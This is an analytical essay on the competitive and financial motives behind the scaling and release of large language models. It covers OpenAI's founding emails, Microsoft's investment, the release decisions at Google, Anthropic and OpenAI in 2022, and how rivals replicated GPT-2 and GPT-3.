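In a July 2017 email, Sutskever gave scientific and competitive motives for scaling that are hard to separate. He wanted OpenAI to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million for equipment and another $5–6 million to run it for a year. He justified the expansion by what larger experiments would reveal, but he also wanted OpenAI to have the best results in the field every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had around 100,000 GPUs. He could only guess at a competitor's hardware, and he was asking Musk for money, so he had some reason to make the gap look large.

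The sums that OpenAI's founders discussed rose quickly over the next two years. All of these come from their emails.

| Date | Who | Sum | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Musk | $1 billion funding commitment | $100 million would look hopeless beside Google's and Facebook's spending |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | Up to $12 million for GPUs soon; under $10 billion of hardware in all | Larger and faster experiments |
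| August 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever, in notes by Musk's aide Shivon Zilis | Much more than $100 million at the outset | The data centre alone would cost that much |
| December 2018 | Musk | Billions of dollars a year | OpenAI would otherwise be irrelevant next to DeepMind and Google |
| March 2019 | Altman, in a draft announcement | Many billions over the coming years | Computing, staff and supercomputers, as the whole field's spending grew |

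Donations fell far short of this. Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million, and its other donors together gave just over twice that, according to a company blog post that Fortune (2024) summarised. The founders spent the summer of 2017 negotiating over a for-profit company instead. The talks collapsed in September because Sutskever and Brockman feared that the proposed structure would give Musk sole control of any artificial general intelligence they built. They wrote to him that they shared his worry about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship" and didn't want to make another one possible.

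In January 2018 Musk said that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He proposed a major expansion of OpenAI, of Tesla's AI work, or both. Karpathy, by then a Tesla employee, thought the best option was to attach OpenAI to Tesla and pay for its research out of car sales. Both men stood to gain from that plan. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt later told jurors Musk had tried to take control of OpenAI and merge it with Tesla.

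But Musk expressed the same fear to people who had no say in the matter. In December 2016 he wrote to associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast, that OpenAI was "not on a path to catch up", and that making it a nonprofit might have been a mistake. The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (2026) describes a similar message to Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve. Musk had little to gain by exaggerating to any of these people, so the fear was probably real, even if he also found it useful.

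Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. A year later OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, which limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. In his draft announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI had needed to scale much faster than planned because of "the exponential growth of compute investments in the field". Taken literally, this means that OpenAI believed in scale and that how fast it had to act depended on other laboratories' spending. But a charity would also be expected to say this when explaining to the public why it now needed investors.

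Both sides at the 2026 trial had reasons to emphasize particular motives. Savitt argued that Musk had cared about winning the AI race with Google and not about OpenAI's nonprofit status, which supported his case that nobody had betrayed Musk. Musk's lawyers focused on a financial motive and questioned Brockman about a 2017 journal entry in which he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was now worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). OpenAI made Sutskever's emails about computing power public on its blog, and they support its case that it needed more money than donors would give.

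Choosing documents in this way can distort our picture of how often the founders thought about Google, money or hardware. But it can't explain away emails that several people wrote over four years, long before anyone sued. Later testimony deserves less trust. Bloomberg's *Musk's Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) reported that the questioning cast some doubt on Musk's version of events. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The court was deciding whether OpenAI had broken its obligations as a charity, so the outcome doesn't show why OpenAI scaled.

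### Why Microsoft paid

Microsoft was first interested in OpenAI as a way to market Azure, its cloud service. In September 2016 it offered $60 million worth of computing for $10 million if OpenAI helped promote Azure. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft agreed to drop the promotion requirement.

By 2019 Microsoft had a more urgent reason to scale. On 12 June, Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, emailed Satya Nadella, its chief executive, and Bill Gates, its co-founder. Part of the email later became public through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google (Nadella and Scott, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*). Scott admitted that he had been dismissive when OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing over game-playing stunts. He took them more seriously once they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not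 easily copy. When he looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models, he became "very, very worried".

Scott's main example was BERT, a language model from Google. Microsoft already had the design, but it needed about six months to train the largest version, with 340 million parameters, because its computing infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had already had BERT for at least six months before that, so by the time Microsoft caught up, Scott wrote, Google had had a year to put the model into its products and move on to larger ones. BERT-like models had just raised Google Search's score by ten percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked, and automatic completion in Gmail was getting "scarily good". He judged Microsoft to be several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

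Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, commenting that it "explains, why I want us to do this". Microsoft later made its first billion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Confino (2024), in Fortune, says the exchange ultimately kick-started Microsoft's AI investment, and Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* makes much the same connection.

The dates suggest a smaller role. Altman had told Musk in December 2018 that he was arranging to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, and in March 2019 that OpenAI was discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment. Nadella's comment also sounds as if he had already made up his mind. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, that Nadella and Scott favoured the deal and only Gates remained unconvinced. Neither the Dota player nor the robot hand had impressed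 him. He wanted an AI that could read books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions about them. In April 2019 OpenAI's researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, and by Hao's account this persuaded him just enough for the deal to go through.

So other companies' models strongly influenced Microsoft's decision, years before ChatGPT. BERT and the products built on it had shown Scott a weakness that he hadn't noticed while rivals were training AI to play games. Microsoft reacted to Google's release by paying for scale, which fits the claim that early releases started the race. It is uncertain how much BERT mattered compared with other considerations, because most of the email's four pages are redacted. The readable part is mainly about Google's lead, which is what mattered in an antitrust case against Google.

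### The argument over GPT-3's size

Microsoft's investment included a new supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia V100s, then the most powerful chips available for training AI. OpenAI's staff disagreed about how to use it. Hao gives the most detailed account of the argument. In *The True Threat of OpenAI*, a review for The Nation, Deck (2025) calls Hao's book a "meticulous history" of the company.

Amodei had come to language models through safety research. His team was teaching AI systems to follow human preferences by having people rate the systems' behaviour, starting with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. He worked with Alec Radford, who had built GPT-1, to produce GPT-2. Its results persuaded Amodei that scaling language models might be the fastest route to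 artificial general intelligence.

OpenAI had just warned that people might misuse GPT-2, and a larger model would be more dangerous. Amodei nevertheless argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as it could but withhold the resulting model, to gain a lead over less careful developers and time to make the model safe. Altman agreed. To get the longest lead, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips at once, when other researchers considered a model trained on a few dozen chips large.

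Many of Amodei's colleagues doubted that it would work. Some wanted to increase the size gradually, which they considered more measured, scientific and predictable. Their case was reasonable, because GPT-3 would have about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and Amodei himself thought the scaling trend had only about an even chance of continuing. Smaller steps would have tested the trend for much less money.

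Amodei won because the other leaders supported him. By Hao's account, Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling transformers, Brockman wanted to keep raising the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. Research conviction can explain why OpenAI built a larger model, but OpenAI could also have acted on that conviction in a series of smaller steps. The wish for a lead accounts for a good deal of the jump's size. If so, competition was part of the reason GPT-3 arrived, by Cottier's estimate, 11 months ahead of the field's expected schedule, even though no rival had released anything like it.

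Hao's book appeared in 2025, when Amodei and Altman were running competing companies. By then, former colleagues of both had reason to claim credit for GPT-3 or to distance themselves from the decision. Amodei's 2019 remark to Hao about human values is harder to discount because he made it before GPT-3 existed.

### Google's large models before ChatGPT

Google seemed much better placed to make this bet. Its researchers had invented the transformer, and it designed its own AI chips. It submitted 83 papers to a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, while the top universities submitted 20 to 30 each. If Sutskever's guess was right, Google Brain alone had more than 160 times as many GPUs as OpenAI in 2017.

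Hao reports that Google's researchers were shocked in June 2020, when OpenAI opened paid access to GPT-3 and they saw what OpenAI had done with their invention. Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool the computing power of its separate language and image projects and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not take up the idea until ChatGPT frightened them into declaring a "code red". Hao also argues that, apart from OpenAI, no company or investor fully committed to scaling before ChatGPT. In her view, that commitment required OpenAI's billionaire backers, its unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money.

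The models that Google's laboratories trained in those years don't fit this account neatly. DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021, and Google announced PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens. The rule that training compute is about six times parameters times tokens gives these totals:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-3 |
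|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 |

Seven months before ChatGPT's release, Google had used about eight times as much computation to train PaLM as OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. That is hard to describe as a refusal to scale, but Hao's account can still be right that Google refused to make one giant model the shared priority of several teams. Google could train PaLM on chips of its own design without committing the rest of the company to language models.

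PaLM and Gopher are strong evidence that large-scale training began before ChatGPT. They are weaker evidence that Google's laboratories acted on research conviction alone, because both models came after GPT-3. Hao reports that DeepMind decided to put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, and Geoffrey Irving similarly told Cottier about the "organizational push" it gave.

Google could also afford to scale without showing anyone the results. Karpathy told Musk in 2018 that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had made about $20 billion in profit in 2016, so it could easily afford to run DeepMind even if DeepMind earned nothing. OpenAI had to persuade outsiders before each large step, and it raised money for the next model by showing them what its existing models could do. Sutskever had told Musk in 2017 that OpenAI's need for money would grow in step with its results. When Gates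 was unimpressed by its work on video games and robots, OpenAI built a better language model to show him.

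## The release decisions of 2022, as insiders describe them

By the autumn of 2022, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had each built a chatbot on a large language model. They had already paid to train those models, so each could decide whether to release its chatbot separately from deciding whether to scale up. Google and Anthropic kept their chatbots private, while OpenAI offered ChatGPT to anyone for free. People at all three companies have since explained these decisions, but most of them spoke after ChatGPT had succeeded, and each had an interest in defending their company.

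### Google's reasons for keeping LaMDA private

Google's chatbot, LaMDA, caused a controversy in 2022 when a Google engineer described it as sentient, according to *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023). Google had not turned it into a public product. Entrepreneur reported that at a company-wide meeting in December, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, an employee asked whether this was a "missed opportunity for Google, considering we've had LaMDA for a while".

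Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, answered that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk". According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, they worried that the system would give answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Gizmodo adds that they feared such mistakes would damage trust in Google's other products. Google has more to lose from a chatbot that invents facts than a start-up with little reputation, because its main business depends on people believing its search results.

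This fits the release claim's account of the time before ChatGPT, when a company had a capable model and a good reason to keep it private. But Dean also said that Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products", so he was describing a delay rather than a refusal. Employees were already asking whether Google had fallen behind, and he may have wanted to reassure them. A product plan from before 30 November would be much better evidence of when Google meant to launch.

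### Anthropic's decision to wait

Anthropic was little more than a year old and had about 50 employees when it finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022. Perrigo reports that the team was in awe of the model and that Amodei knew a release could bring the company fame and fortune. Amodei chose to continue internal safety testing instead. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Perrigo thinks the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

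Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he suspected he had done the right thing, "but it's not totally clear-cut". He sounded surer in February 2026, when he said on a podcast quoted by NDTV that Anthropic had feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. On the same podcast, he estimated that the world had gained a few months. He called the decision "very commercially expensive" because Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

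Amodei gave the same reason in both interviews, which makes it more credible. But by 2026 the story had become part of Anthropic's case that it could be trusted. Amodei told it alongside other examples of times the company had made a sacrifice, such as supporting policies that annoyed its chip suppliers. Neither interview rules out more ordinary reasons for waiting, such as a small staff or an unfinished product.

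Amodei compared his position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if neither did. By his account, Anthropic was willing to wait as long as everyone else waited, and it decided to release Claude once "someone else did". In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a company would release its model even if it were certain that its rivals would hold back. If several companies follow Anthropic's rule instead, none of them launches until one believes that another is about to.

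### How OpenAI came to launch ChatGPT

Developers had been able to use GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, through OpenAI's paid interface since March 2022, and OpenAI had since finished training GPT-4, which was much stronger. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on ChatGPT, told Manke that this was why nobody at the company was very excited about the chatbot. Thirty or forty friends and family members had tried it and liked it, but "no one really raved about it".

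A few weeks before ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's executives spent an entire meeting debating whether to release it. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, recalled in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that some people doubted whether it was the right thing to do or worth the company's time. OpenAI had a limited number of GPUs, and it thought of itself mainly as a maker of tools for developers and businesses. Altman favoured "just trying it".

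ChatGPT launched two weeks after Altman approved it, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023). Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside ChatGPT* describes the work as a ten-day sprint. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, recalled on the OpenAI podcast that there was still "a real decision" the night before about whether to go ahead. The team also changed the name from "Chat with GPT-3.5" to ChatGPT that night.

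OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular. Greg Brockman, the president, told them the day before the launch that he expected no more than one Twitter thread with 5,000 likes. Some employees bet on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a magazine passage that Willison (2023) quotes. ChatGPT reached one million users in five days. The same passage describes a launch so quiet that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not know it had happened.

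OpenAI's board did not know in advance either. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert from Georgetown University who was on the board at the time, said that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Altman did not deny this. He replied that the underlying model had been available for about eight months, that nobody expected the public's reaction, and that he had often discussed OpenAI's wider release plans with the board. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, which quotes his reply, concludes that Toner's claim is true but not clearly a big deal, since nobody has shown that Altman broke a rule about what to report.

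The board's absence also matters to the dispute over the race. OpenAI's nonprofit board existed to put the company's mission ahead of profit, so it was an obvious place to ask how a launch might affect Google or Anthropic, but it could not raise the question because it had not heard about the launch. The executives debated the launch themselves, but the doubts Lightcap described were about whether the product was worth OpenAI's time and chips.

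### Fear of a rival, or a wish to learn from users?

Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives had feared a rival would upstage them by releasing a chatbot first. Hao is more specific in *Empire of AI*, reporting that OpenAI's leaders had heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot. Both journalists relied on people inside OpenAI, possibly some of the same people, so Hao's account is not fully independent confirmation of Roose's.

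The rumour was right that Anthropic had a chatbot it could launch, but wrong about its plans, because Anthropic was holding the chatbot back to avoid starting a race. If Hao is right, OpenAI released ChatGPT partly because it expected Anthropic to beat it. The competition that people usually blame on ChatGPT would then be one reason ChatGPT came out when it did.

OpenAI says it wanted to learn from users. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, has said that the developer interface made it hard to improve models quickly, because each change broke customers' applications. OpenAI also heard from those customers rather than directly from the people using their applications. According to *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, an unofficial summary of an interview, volunteers from across the company spent a couple of months on narrower prototypes such as meeting bots and coding tools. Testers kept trying to use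 them for other tasks, so the team concluded that it should release something open-ended.

OpenAI was experimenting with consumer tools before the two-week deadline, so the rumour did not give it the idea for the product. It already had a stronger model, GPT-4, but it had a reason to release GPT-3.5 first, since feedback on that model could help it prepare GPT-4. Roose reported that executives had this benefit in mind and also feared being upstaged.

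But a wish to learn from users doesn't explain the hurry, because OpenAI could have learned the same things in January, after more testing. Fear of a rival is a good explanation for a two-week deadline, although not the only one. Lightcap described Altman as someone who moves quickly from topic to topic, and Turley tells other product managers that being "maximally accelerated" beats perfection. A company with those habits might set a short deadline for any experiment it considered minor.

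OpenAI's low expectations seem at first to count against the fear of a rival. If Brockman thought hardly anyone would notice ChatGPT, why would it matter who launched first? A simple calculation shows how both could be true. Suppose waiting is worth W to the company if no rival launches and L if one does, and launching now is worth F. If the company thinks a rival will launch with probability p, it should go first when

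F > (1 − p) × W + p × L

or, rearranged, when

p > (W − F) / (W − L)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that W is 10 and L is 2. If an early launch is risky or expensive, F might be 8, and the company should go first only if it thinks a rival launch is more than 25% likely. If an early launch seems cheap and harmless, F might be 9.5, and the threshold falls to about 6%. The same pattern holds for other numbers, so a weak rumour of a rival launch can be enough for a company to bring forward a launch it regards as a small experiment.

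The two motives are compatible. The wish for feedback best explains why OpenAI wanted a general chatbot for the public, and fear of a rival best explains the November launch. The second explanation is less certain because it rests on anonymous sources and no executive has confirmed it on the record. A message from mid-November giving the reason for the deadline would settle the question.

Either way, OpenAI's motive is weak evidence about ChatGPT's effect on everyone else. Even if OpenAI launched it out of fear, the launch could still have given Google a new reason to hurry. The rumour does weaken the idea that nobody was racing until a product came out. It also suggests that a company can achieve only so much by quietly holding a model back. Anthropic kept Claude from the public, but rivals apparently heard about it anyway, and they had no way of knowing that Anthropic intended to wait.

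### What Google and Microsoft did next

Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red", an internal emergency, in December 2022. In early February 2023, Pichai promised investors that the public would be able to use Google's latest AI "very soon". On 6 February, he announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA. Google first gave it to "trusted testers", then opened it to the public in March.

Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT's launch and less than two months after Dean's warning about reputational risk. It had not solved the problem that he and Pichai described. At a company meeting reported by Fortune (2023) in March, an employee pointed out that such models are good at sounding human but not at getting facts right, and asked why the first big use should be search. Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, answered that "Bard is not search" but admitted that Google couldn't stop people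 from using it that way. The model and its main weakness were the same as in December, and the main difference was that a competitor now had millions of users.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had worked at Google for a decade, described the change in similar terms when he left in May 2023. He told The New York Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of AI until the previous year. In his view, Google began racing to deploy it because Microsoft had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, which threatened Google's core business. Hinton left so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he praised Google's earlier caution, so he was not simply defending Google's decision to hurry.

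His explanation shifts some of the responsibility from OpenAI to Microsoft. But Google declared its emergency weeks before Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February, and it announced Bard on 6 February. If Bing was the main threat, Google was reacting to a launch it expected, as OpenAI may have done in November.

Microsoft's part is harder to attribute to ChatGPT alone. Its $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January 2023 extended a partnership that began in 2019. The Wall Street Journal had reported in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, that the two companies were in advanced talks about more funding. ChatGPT's success may well have increased the sum or helped to close the deal. Microsoft later confirmed that its Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained before it released ChatGPT.

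The table separates what already existed from what happened after the launch.

| Event | What existed before 30 November 2022 | What ChatGPT probably changed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's $10 billion investment, January 2023 | A partnership since 2019 and talks about more money | Perhaps the size or timing of the deal |
| Bard, announced in February 2023 | LaMDA, and a general intention to use such models in products | The launch date and the amount of risk Google accepted |
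| Bing's chatbot, February 2023 | GPT-4 | The commercial case for putting it into search quickly |
| Claude's public release, March 2023 | A trained model that Anthropic was holding back | Anthropic's reason to keep waiting |
| GPT-4's release, March 2023 | The trained model, and OpenAI's plan to release it gradually | Little that the public accounts reveal |

All of these products relied on models, or on work on models, that predated ChatGPT, so its launch first affected when companies released what they had and how much risk they accepted. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* similarly claims only that ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment". We can't tell from the first four months whether the launch also led companies to train larger models, because a new training run takes longer than that to plan and finish.

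Some efforts to compete with ChatGPT were new. By the end of February 2023, Elon Musk was approaching researchers about starting a laboratory to build an alternative, according to a news report quoted by a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Musk had feared losing to DeepMind since 2015, and he also complained that OpenAI's safeguards made its chatbot too "woke". His laboratory is a clearer example than Google of ChatGPT bringing in a competitor, because Google was already competing.

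### Whether Anthropic's delay was a useful signal

In October 2023, while she was still on OpenAI's board, Toner and several co-authors published *Decoding Intentions* through CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown. The brief is about how governments and companies can convince others of their intentions when anyone can claim to be careful. It recommends costly signals, which are statements or actions that will cost the sender something if it fails to keep its word. It describes four kinds:

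- tying hands, or making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break
- sunk costs, which the sender pays at the start and cannot recover
- installment costs, which the sender will go on paying in the future
- reducible costs, which the sender pays at the start but can later earn back

Toner and her co-authors classed Anthropic's delay as an installment cost, since the company gave up revenue it might have earned by releasing Claude early. They wrote that Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". They considered the risk report that OpenAI published with GPT-4 a less effective signal.

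The reasoning is sound, though incomplete. A careless company can easily promise to be careful, so such a promise is weak evidence of care. A company that cares only about profit would be unlikely to give up a profitable launch.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude worked poorly as a signal to the companies it was meant to restrain, because in the autumn of 2022 OpenAI's leaders apparently believed that Anthropic was about to launch. A public promise to hold Claude back, a type of signal called "tying hands", might have reassured them, but every other company would also have learned that Claude existed and was worth copying.

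The size of the sacrifice is also easy to overstate. We now know that a popular chatbot can be worth billions, but almost nobody at OpenAI expected that, and Anthropic's managers can't have been certain of it either. Their intentions should be judged by what they expected to give up when they decided, which may have been much less.

The brief became part of a larger conflict at OpenAI. According to Futurism, Altman reprimanded Toner in an email, saying the brief put the company at risk during a federal investigation into a data breach. Hetzner reports that Toner told an interviewer Altman then lied to other board members to try to push her out. Altman has said he disagrees very significantly with her recollection. The board fired him in November 2023, but he returned within days and Toner resigned. Both therefore have personal reasons to see the ChatGPT launch in a particular way, though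 Toner published her view of Anthropic's delay before the firing.

### Altman's argument for releasing early

Altman made the opposing case in February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that society will adjust better to a series of gradually improving systems than to the sudden arrival of one very powerful system, which he called a "one shot to get it right" scenario. Releasing each system, he wrote, lets people see its benefits and faults for themselves, gives governments time to regulate, and shows developers which problems they have to fix.

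Events after ChatGPT give this some support. Perrigo writes that the chatbot alerted regulators to dangers Amodei had worried about for years, and Amodei testified before the US Senate within eight months. Google's private tests of LaMDA had not had that effect. The launch also partly followed the gradual pattern, because the public could use GPT-3.5 some months before the stronger GPT-4.

Altman's second argument was about overhang. He thought it safest for powerful AI to arrive soon but then improve slowly. If developers wait, computers keep getting better, and the first company to resume can make a sudden leap. Suppose a fixed budget buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year. If developers train a new model every year, each one uses 1.5 times as much as the last, but if they all stop for four years and then resume with the same budget, the next model uses about five times as much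 (1.5^4).

These two arguments support different decisions. The first supports showing people models that already exist, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, and the second supports training larger models sooner. Launching ChatGPT used up hardly any of the overhang in computing power, since OpenAI had already trained the model. Instead, it reduced the gap between what the laboratories had and what the public knew about. Amodei also used "overhang" for that gap when he called Anthropic's unreleased Claude a "one-time overhang". A company can gain time by keeping such a model private, but it loses that advantage once it or a competitor releases one.

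A launch can also worsen the overhang in computing power. If ChatGPT's success persuades investors to double their spending each year, the computing power behind the largest model will triple each year instead of growing by half (2 × 1.5 = 3). After two years it will have grown ninefold, more than it jumped after the four-year pause. Altman later tried to raise money to expand chip manufacturing, which critics found hard to reconcile with a worry about too much unused computing power.

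Critics also object that the argument can justify any speed. Some computing power is always unused, and next year there will be more of it. Someone who accepts the argument for training a large model today will have the same reason to train one tomorrow, whether or not the safety problems are solved. Anyone using the argument to recommend a particular speed would also have to say how long researchers and governments need between one model and the next.

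Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought a company should wait until society "has fully adapted" to each model and safety researchers have learned everything they can from it before moving on to the next. One of his readers replied that society hasn't fully adapted to sugar, cars or social media. Another, a safety researcher, wrote that nobody yet understood the inner workings of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By Alexander's test, developers might still be waiting to move on from AlexNet, which was ten years old when ChatGPT came out, so his rule can justify almost any delay. Altman's argument is similarly open-ended because it can justify almost any speed.

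Altman wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the harms of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. He included "accelerating an unsafe race" among those harms but did not say how OpenAI would recognise such a race. Google had declared its code red two months earlier and announced Bard that same month, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. That week Altman warned in a television interview that some other developers would leave out safety limits that OpenAI imposed, Mollman (2023) reported.

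He could have taken that as a reason to slow down and give careless competitors less to chase. Some of Alexander's readers argued against slowing down, because no other company would stop if OpenAI did and at least one developer at the frontier should care about safety. Anthropic, or any other company that trusted itself more than its rivals, could make the same argument for staying close behind OpenAI.

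## What rivals did after GPT-2, GPT-3 and o1 were published

How closely rivals can follow OpenAI depends partly on what they can learn from its announcements. OpenAI described GPT-2 in 2019 but held back the full model for nine months. In 2020 it published a detailed paper on GPT-3 but did not release the weights. When it launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it disclosed little more than the general approach and the results. Outsiders could get the weights of a comparable model about six months after GPT-2, 23 months after GPT-3 and four months after o1. These gaps are hard to interpret because a rival that follows quickly may have copied OpenAI or may already have been working on the same idea.

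### GPT-2 and the students who rebuilt it

OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, for fear of misuse. It also withheld the training code and the dataset. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing the model, acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. OpenAI hoped to limit how many organizations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

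OpenAI withheld GPT-2 from competitors, but the same post gave them an argument for scaling, 15 months before the GPT-3 paper. GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of GPT-1, with more than ten times the parameters and data, and OpenAI expected further gains from more computing power and text. Amodei and Sutskever were among the post's authors.

Solaiman and colleagues describe how OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, with a version of 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between stages, OpenAI also watched what other developers could do. In May it defended releasing the 355-million version partly on the ground that many of them could already train a similar model, so it had less reason to hold back.

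By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed OpenAI in staging their releases. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a version of its text generator that matched the size of models already available. According to Cottier's research, it did so out of respect for its colleagues at OpenAI, although it disagreed about how dangerous GPT-2 was.

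This restraint ended soon afterwards at Brown University. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had rebuilt the full-size GPT-2. They adapted the code of Grover, from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington, and collected their own text from web pages linked on Reddit. OpenAI had published few details of how it cleaned its data, and the team tried to contact GPT-2's developers without success. Even so, the copy predicted text about as well as the original on most of the test datasets.

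The training run used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. Gokaslan and colleagues released the weights, arguing that many others could do the same work and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text.

OpenAI's staged release kept a full-size GPT-2 from the general public for about six months, but it did much less to restrain large companies. In August 2019 the chip company Nvidia trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the original. Nvidia published the training code but not the weights. This made commercial sense because the code helped other developers train models on Nvidia's chips, while with a free model some of them would not have needed to train their own.

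Withholding GPT-2 also brought OpenAI into the public eye, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The article reports that some researchers called the decision a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt. If rivals mainly need to hear that a model is worth building, a well-publicised refusal to release it may encourage them to build their own.

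Falling training costs limit how long a model stays expensive to copy. In January 2026 Karpathy calculated, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that training GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 in 2019 and that he could now train a better model for about $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, the cost of training GPT-3, which Cottier estimates at $12 million, would take about six years to fall to $50,000, the cost of the students' run.

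### How Cottier traced GPT-3's spread

Cottier spent about 500 hours on his 2022 project for Rethink Priorities. He wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and interviewed or emailed about 30 people, 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was a dense network (one that uses all its parameters on every token) trained to predict the next piece of text, and if its training took at least 10^23 operations, about a third of what GPT-3 used. Seven of his nine cases qualified. The other two were weaker models that he included because their histories were useful.

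Cottier distinguished four ways in which a developer could come to have such a model:

- Open publication, when the original developer makes the model public or allows someone else to.
- Replication, when another developer trains a model with the same design from scratch and gets within 2% of the original's performance.
- Incremental research, when a developer makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets a comparable or better model.
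- Multiple discovery, when two developers reach the same result independently.

In a count that went beyond his detailed case studies, he found nine GPT-3-like models from before May 2022, excluding GPT-3 itself, and classed all nine as incremental research. Google's PaLM was much larger than GPT-3, for example, and DeepMind trained Chinchilla on far more text. A company that can afford a training run of this size gains little prestige from repeating another group's result, so it usually tries to improve on that result.

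The time to the first exact copy of a model is a poor measure of how far behind rivals were. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first successful explicit replication, Meta's OPT-175B, appeared 23 months after the paper. But Meta's project took only 78 days, including 33 days of training, so most of the 23 months had passed before Meta began.

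Even the 23-month figure depends on Cottier's cutoff for counting a model as equal to GPT-3. He set it at 2% lower accuracy, which he admitted was somewhat arbitrary. OPT-175B only just qualified, because it was about 2% less accurate on average across 14 tests.

Announcement dates can mislead too. DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year after training it. Someone relying on public announcements would conclude that the first competitor was HyperCLOVA, from the South Korean company Naver, a year after GPT-3, and that DeepMind took 19 months to catch up, a year longer than it actually did.

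### What slowed the followers and what helped them

For most developers, the main obstacle was the cost of computing. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost OpenAI about $12 million (90% range $5–33 million) and Meta about $1.7 million. Including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing and Meta about $6 million. Meta benefited from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, and from software and know-how that others had since published.

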